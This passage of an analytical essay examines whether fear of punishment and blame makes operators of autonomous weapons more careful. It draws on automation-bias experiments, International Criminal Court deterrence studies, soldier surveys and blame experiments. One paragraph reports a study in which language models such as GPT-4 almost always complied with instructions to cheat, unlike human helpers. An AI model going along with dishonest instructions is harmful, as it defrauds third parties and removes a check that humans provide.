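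The inquiry into the Tornado avoided this mistake. It listed eight factors that contributed to the airmen's deaths, including the computer's criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications equipment and the planning of the flight routes, and it did not accuse the crew of breaking any rule. But its purpose was to prevent another accident, whereas a court martial tries a particular defendant. The officers who decided how much time she would have to think may not even be witnesses.

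## Whether fear of punishment changes what people do

The threat of a court martial can protect people only if it makes someone more careful. Zając's sanction criterion assumes that the threat has this effect on people with influence over a weapon. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on people who operate autonomous weapons, so the evidence comes from experiments in simulated cockpits, surveys of soldiers, records of civil wars, and games that students play for small sums of money.

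### Answering for mistakes made with a machine

In the 1990s psychologists began to study how far people rely on automated aids. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to flag six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

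Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, then tested whether students would do better if they expected to have to justify themselves. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but those who expected to answer for other things, such as their speed, did not.

A targeting officer might face a court martial if she approves an attack on the wrong man, but if her superior asks her every evening how many targets she has approved, in practice she is held accountable mostly for speed. An army that wants the threat of punishment to make her careful has to change what it asks her about each day.

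Professionals may also react differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did make fewer errors. This does not prove that feeling accountable made them careful, since careful people may be more inclined to feel that way. But an extra threat would plausibly add little for people already answerable for their passengers' lives. Trained officers are probably more like these pilots than the students.

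The experiment closest to a weapon operator's job also used students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task with a decision aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

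Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only these two published studies of accountability and automation, apparently overlooking the work with pilots. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. No researcher stayed in the room. The two groups shared resources differently and got different scores, but those expecting an interview did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long such effects last. An interview in half an hour is easy to keep in mind, but an operator may supervise a weapon for years without anyone questioning her.

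### Whether prosecution deters war crimes

The threat of prosecution is much more serious than an interview, but also more remote. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, counted the civilians killed intentionally by 101 states with a recent history of civil war, and by 264 rebel groups, between 1989 and 2011. They estimate that joining the court reduced a government's killings by about 47%. Killings were also lower when the court's prosecutor was more active. The effect was weaker on rebels, except those who wanted to be seen as legitimate.

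Jo and Simmons distinguish *prosecutorial deterrence*, the fear of a trial, from *social deterrence*, the fear of informal consequences such as losing foreign aid or public support. These are close to Zając's legal and moral sanctions. Jo and Simmons argue that the two kinds of deterrence strengthen each other. Each additional human rights organisation was associated with an estimated three to six fewer killings in states that had joined the court, but with almost no difference in other states.

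Critics doubt that the court caused the decline. States often join after a change of government, when their new leaders have already decided to stop killing civilians. OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* argues that the court can hardly have deterred such states and at best kept them from backsliding. Jo and Simmons controlled for the type of government and earlier human rights trials, among other things, but statistical controls cannot completely rule out that the new leaders' decision explains the decline. The court can prevent backsliding only if somebody in the government takes the threat of prosecution seriously, so even on the critics' account, it may deter some people.

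The study is less informative about autonomous weapons than about massacres. It leaves out unintended deaths, and most wrongful deaths from these weapons would probably be unintended. A commander can take more care with her drone, but she cannot choose to prevent all its mistakes in the way a government can choose not to massacre a village. The study also measures what governments did, not whether individual officers feared punishment. The United States, Russia and Israel all have advanced autonomous weapons but do not belong to the court.

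### How likely punishment is

Jo and Simmons also report that a growing number of criminologists agree that, for ordinary crime, the likelihood of punishment, and to some extent its speed, deters people more than its severity does. The evidence includes surveys and experiments on tax evasion, theft and sexual assault. A large study of developing countries found that crime tended to fall as conviction rates rose, whether or not a country had the death penalty.

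Suppose that an officer who carelessly launches a drone has one chance in 1,000 of going to prison for 20 years. Her expected sentence is about a week (0.001 × 7,305 days). Doubling the 20 years to 40 would add another week. A one in ten chance of a single year in prison would bring the expected sentence to more than five weeks. If people respond more to likelihood than to severity, the shorter but likelier sentence would influence her even more than expected from these figures.

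Convictions for war crimes are rare. When Jo and Simmons wrote, the International Criminal Court had existed for well over a decade and had indicted only about 35 people. Several of its critics concluded that such a small risk could not deter anyone, but rare convictions alone do not prove this, because a threat that always worked would never lead to a conviction. Still, an officer who knows that the American military prosecuted nobody over Kunduz or Kabul can reasonably expect a reprimand at worst.

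Armies would therefore probably gain more from small penalties that officers expect to receive than from long sentences that hardly anyone serves. This is another reason to punish careless launches even when nobody dies. Autonomous weapons could make wrongdoing easier to detect, because a drone's recording of an attack remains unless someone deletes it, while soldiers may keep quiet to protect a friend. The recordings raise the chance of punishment only if investigators look at them, including those of attacks that nobody has complained about.

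### What restrains soldiers

In 2004 the Red Cross advised armed forces to teach the laws of war as orders backed by punishment and not as a moral matter, because it thought moral values too changeable to rely on. Terry and McQuinn's Red Cross study, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, revised this advice after surveying 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. The threat of punishment influenced the soldiers, especially officers, and they took their own country's military law much more seriously than international law. But the opinions of their comrades and the values of their army influenced them more.

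In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some were also told that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, some were told that most of the unit thought it unethical, and some were told both. Officers turned against the attack most strongly when they were told both. In other experiments, soldiers were more restrained when more of their comrades opposed an operation, but once half the group objected, further objections had less and less effect.

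These were answers to a questionnaire, and people may behave worse under pressure. At Australia's Royal Military College, instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week and then tried to involve them in simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and the recordings shocked them afterwards.

Comrades can also undermine the rules. Between 1971 and 2009, Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its armed forces, yet new cases kept appearing. Terry and McQuinn explain that soldiers who put loyalty to their unit first may hide its members' misconduct. An operator's comrades may be the other people in a targeting office. If they all approve names in 20 seconds, an operator who takes 20 minutes will have to explain why, whatever the law requires.

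Training may do more than threats. In *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, Bell (2024) surveyed 1,126 American officer trainees at the start or end of their courses. One question was whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. Cadets finishing four years at the US Military Academy, which teaches the laws of war and military ethics intensively, put civilians ahead of their unit's safety. Shorter or part-time courses barely changed trainees' answers to this question. Civilian university students' answers did not change either, so age alone probably does not explain the cadets' answers.

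Bell also surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, who reported that officers from the academy enforced the laws of war more often than other officers but were no stricter about other rules. Veterans whose leaders had told them that protecting civilians was "the right thing to do" also said their units gave it higher priority. Veterans may remember their units too kindly, and the academy may attract people who already care about the laws of war.

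These results may be encouraging for some autonomous weapons. The shorter courses did make trainees more willing to give up a military objective to protect civilians, as long as their own soldiers' safety was not at stake. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law* likewise reports that concern for one's own forces competes with restraint. An officer who recalls a drone usually loses a target but no soldiers, so even modest training might be enough to get her to do it. The crew of a defensive missile battery, who may die if they hesitate, would need much more training.

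### Whether people blame the human when a machine kills

A moral sanction can deter the person who sent the weapon only if other people blame her or she blames herself, so she has less to fear if everyone blames the weapon instead.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested this with Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. Their 307 participants, recruited online in the United States, Japan and Germany, read a version in which a general has sent the aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot was an experienced man called Woods for half the participants and an AI system called EMEX2 for the rest. Participants rated how responsible the pilot and the general were from 1 to 7.

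Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine less responsible than Woods, but still rated it above the midpoint on average, which Sparrow would not have expected. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, in all three countries. But they blamed him less than they blamed Woods for the same killing. The average rating for pilot and general together hardly differed between the two versions.

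So some of the blame that would have fallen on a human pilot seems to move to the general, and some to the machine, where it cannot make anyone more careful. A general who cares about public opinion would therefore have more reason to worry about sending EMEX2 than about sending Woods. However, participants heard nothing about how well the general in the study had tested the machine, so they may have assumed he was reckless to use it.

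*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles that determined another person's pay. Each could submit their own answers or hand the task to a substitute, which was another participant in some sessions and an algorithm in others. The algorithm made as many mistakes as people did. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 4 euros.

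When things went wrong, people who had relied on another participant did no better than people who had used their own answers. People who had relied on the algorithm received an average of 1.30 euros, against 0.85 for those in the same sessions who had failed by themselves. The researchers describe this as avoiding punishment, although even those who failed received a reward on average. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and only small sums were at stake. Participants also did not take advantage of it. About 56 percent handed the job to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

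The two experiments make different comparisons, so their results need not conflict. Feier and colleagues compared people who used a machine with people who did the job themselves. Kneer and Christen compared two ways of delegating, since the general in their experiment never flies the aircraft. An officer could well receive more blame for sending a drone than for sending a pilot, but less than for carrying out the attack herself.

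She might also blame herself less. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans online according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for what to report, about 75 percent were honest. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were honest.

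Köbis and colleagues think the dial let people benefit from cheating without having to say they wanted it. People who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, so the machine alone was not the reason. The same temptation could affect an officer who orders a drone to "clear the valley quickly", although cheating for a few cents is very different from killing. Writing down how many civilian deaths she will accept would make it much harder for her to ignore what she is asking for. Human helpers also provided a check that the machines did not. About half of them refused to cheat fully when told to, although they were paid to obey, while language models such as GPT-4 almost always complied.

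### When fear costs lives

Fear of blame can also make people choose the more dangerous option, as the delay over insulin at the Food and Drug Administration suggests. Suppose again that infantry wrongly kill someone on 3 percent of missions and a drone does so on 2 percent. A commander who wants only to avoid blame will send the infantry if she expects more than one and a half times as much blame for a drone's mistake as for an infantryman's, because the infantry make mistakes one and a half times as often. Over 1,000 missions, her choice would lead to about ten more deaths, assuming one death per mistake. Kneer and Christen's results suggest that the public might well push her toward sending the infantry, although a rating scale cannot show whether the difference in blame is that large. Concern for her own soldiers would give her a reason to send the drone instead.

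An operator who has to approve a machine's recommendations could make the opposite mistake. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the people on her screen are enemy fighters about to attack. Let *L* be the blame she expects if she spares them and they do attack, and *K* the blame if she kills them and they turn out to be civilians. If she cares only about blame, she will approve the attack when

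p × L > (1 − p) × K

or, in other words, when *p* is greater than K / (K + L). If she expects equal blame for both mistakes, she will approve the attack when she thinks it more likely than not that they are fighters. But suppose that the machine has recommended the attack, and that she can expect only a quarter as much blame for following it as for wrongly overruling it. She will then approve whenever *p* is above 20 percent, even if she thinks the people are nearly four times as likely to be civilians.

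People adjust their decisions to please whoever will judge them, although few officers think only about blame and hardly any would do the calculation. Wilkins cites a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability improves people's thinking most when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. Similarly, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who anticipate what a third party would prefer sometimes make worse decisions. An operator usually knows which answer her superiors would prefer.

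A harsher penalty for killing civilians would do little to change what an operator does if she could still avoid it by pointing to the machine's recommendation. The army would have to judge her by what she could see for herself and whether she had time to look, both when she followed the machine and when she overruled it.
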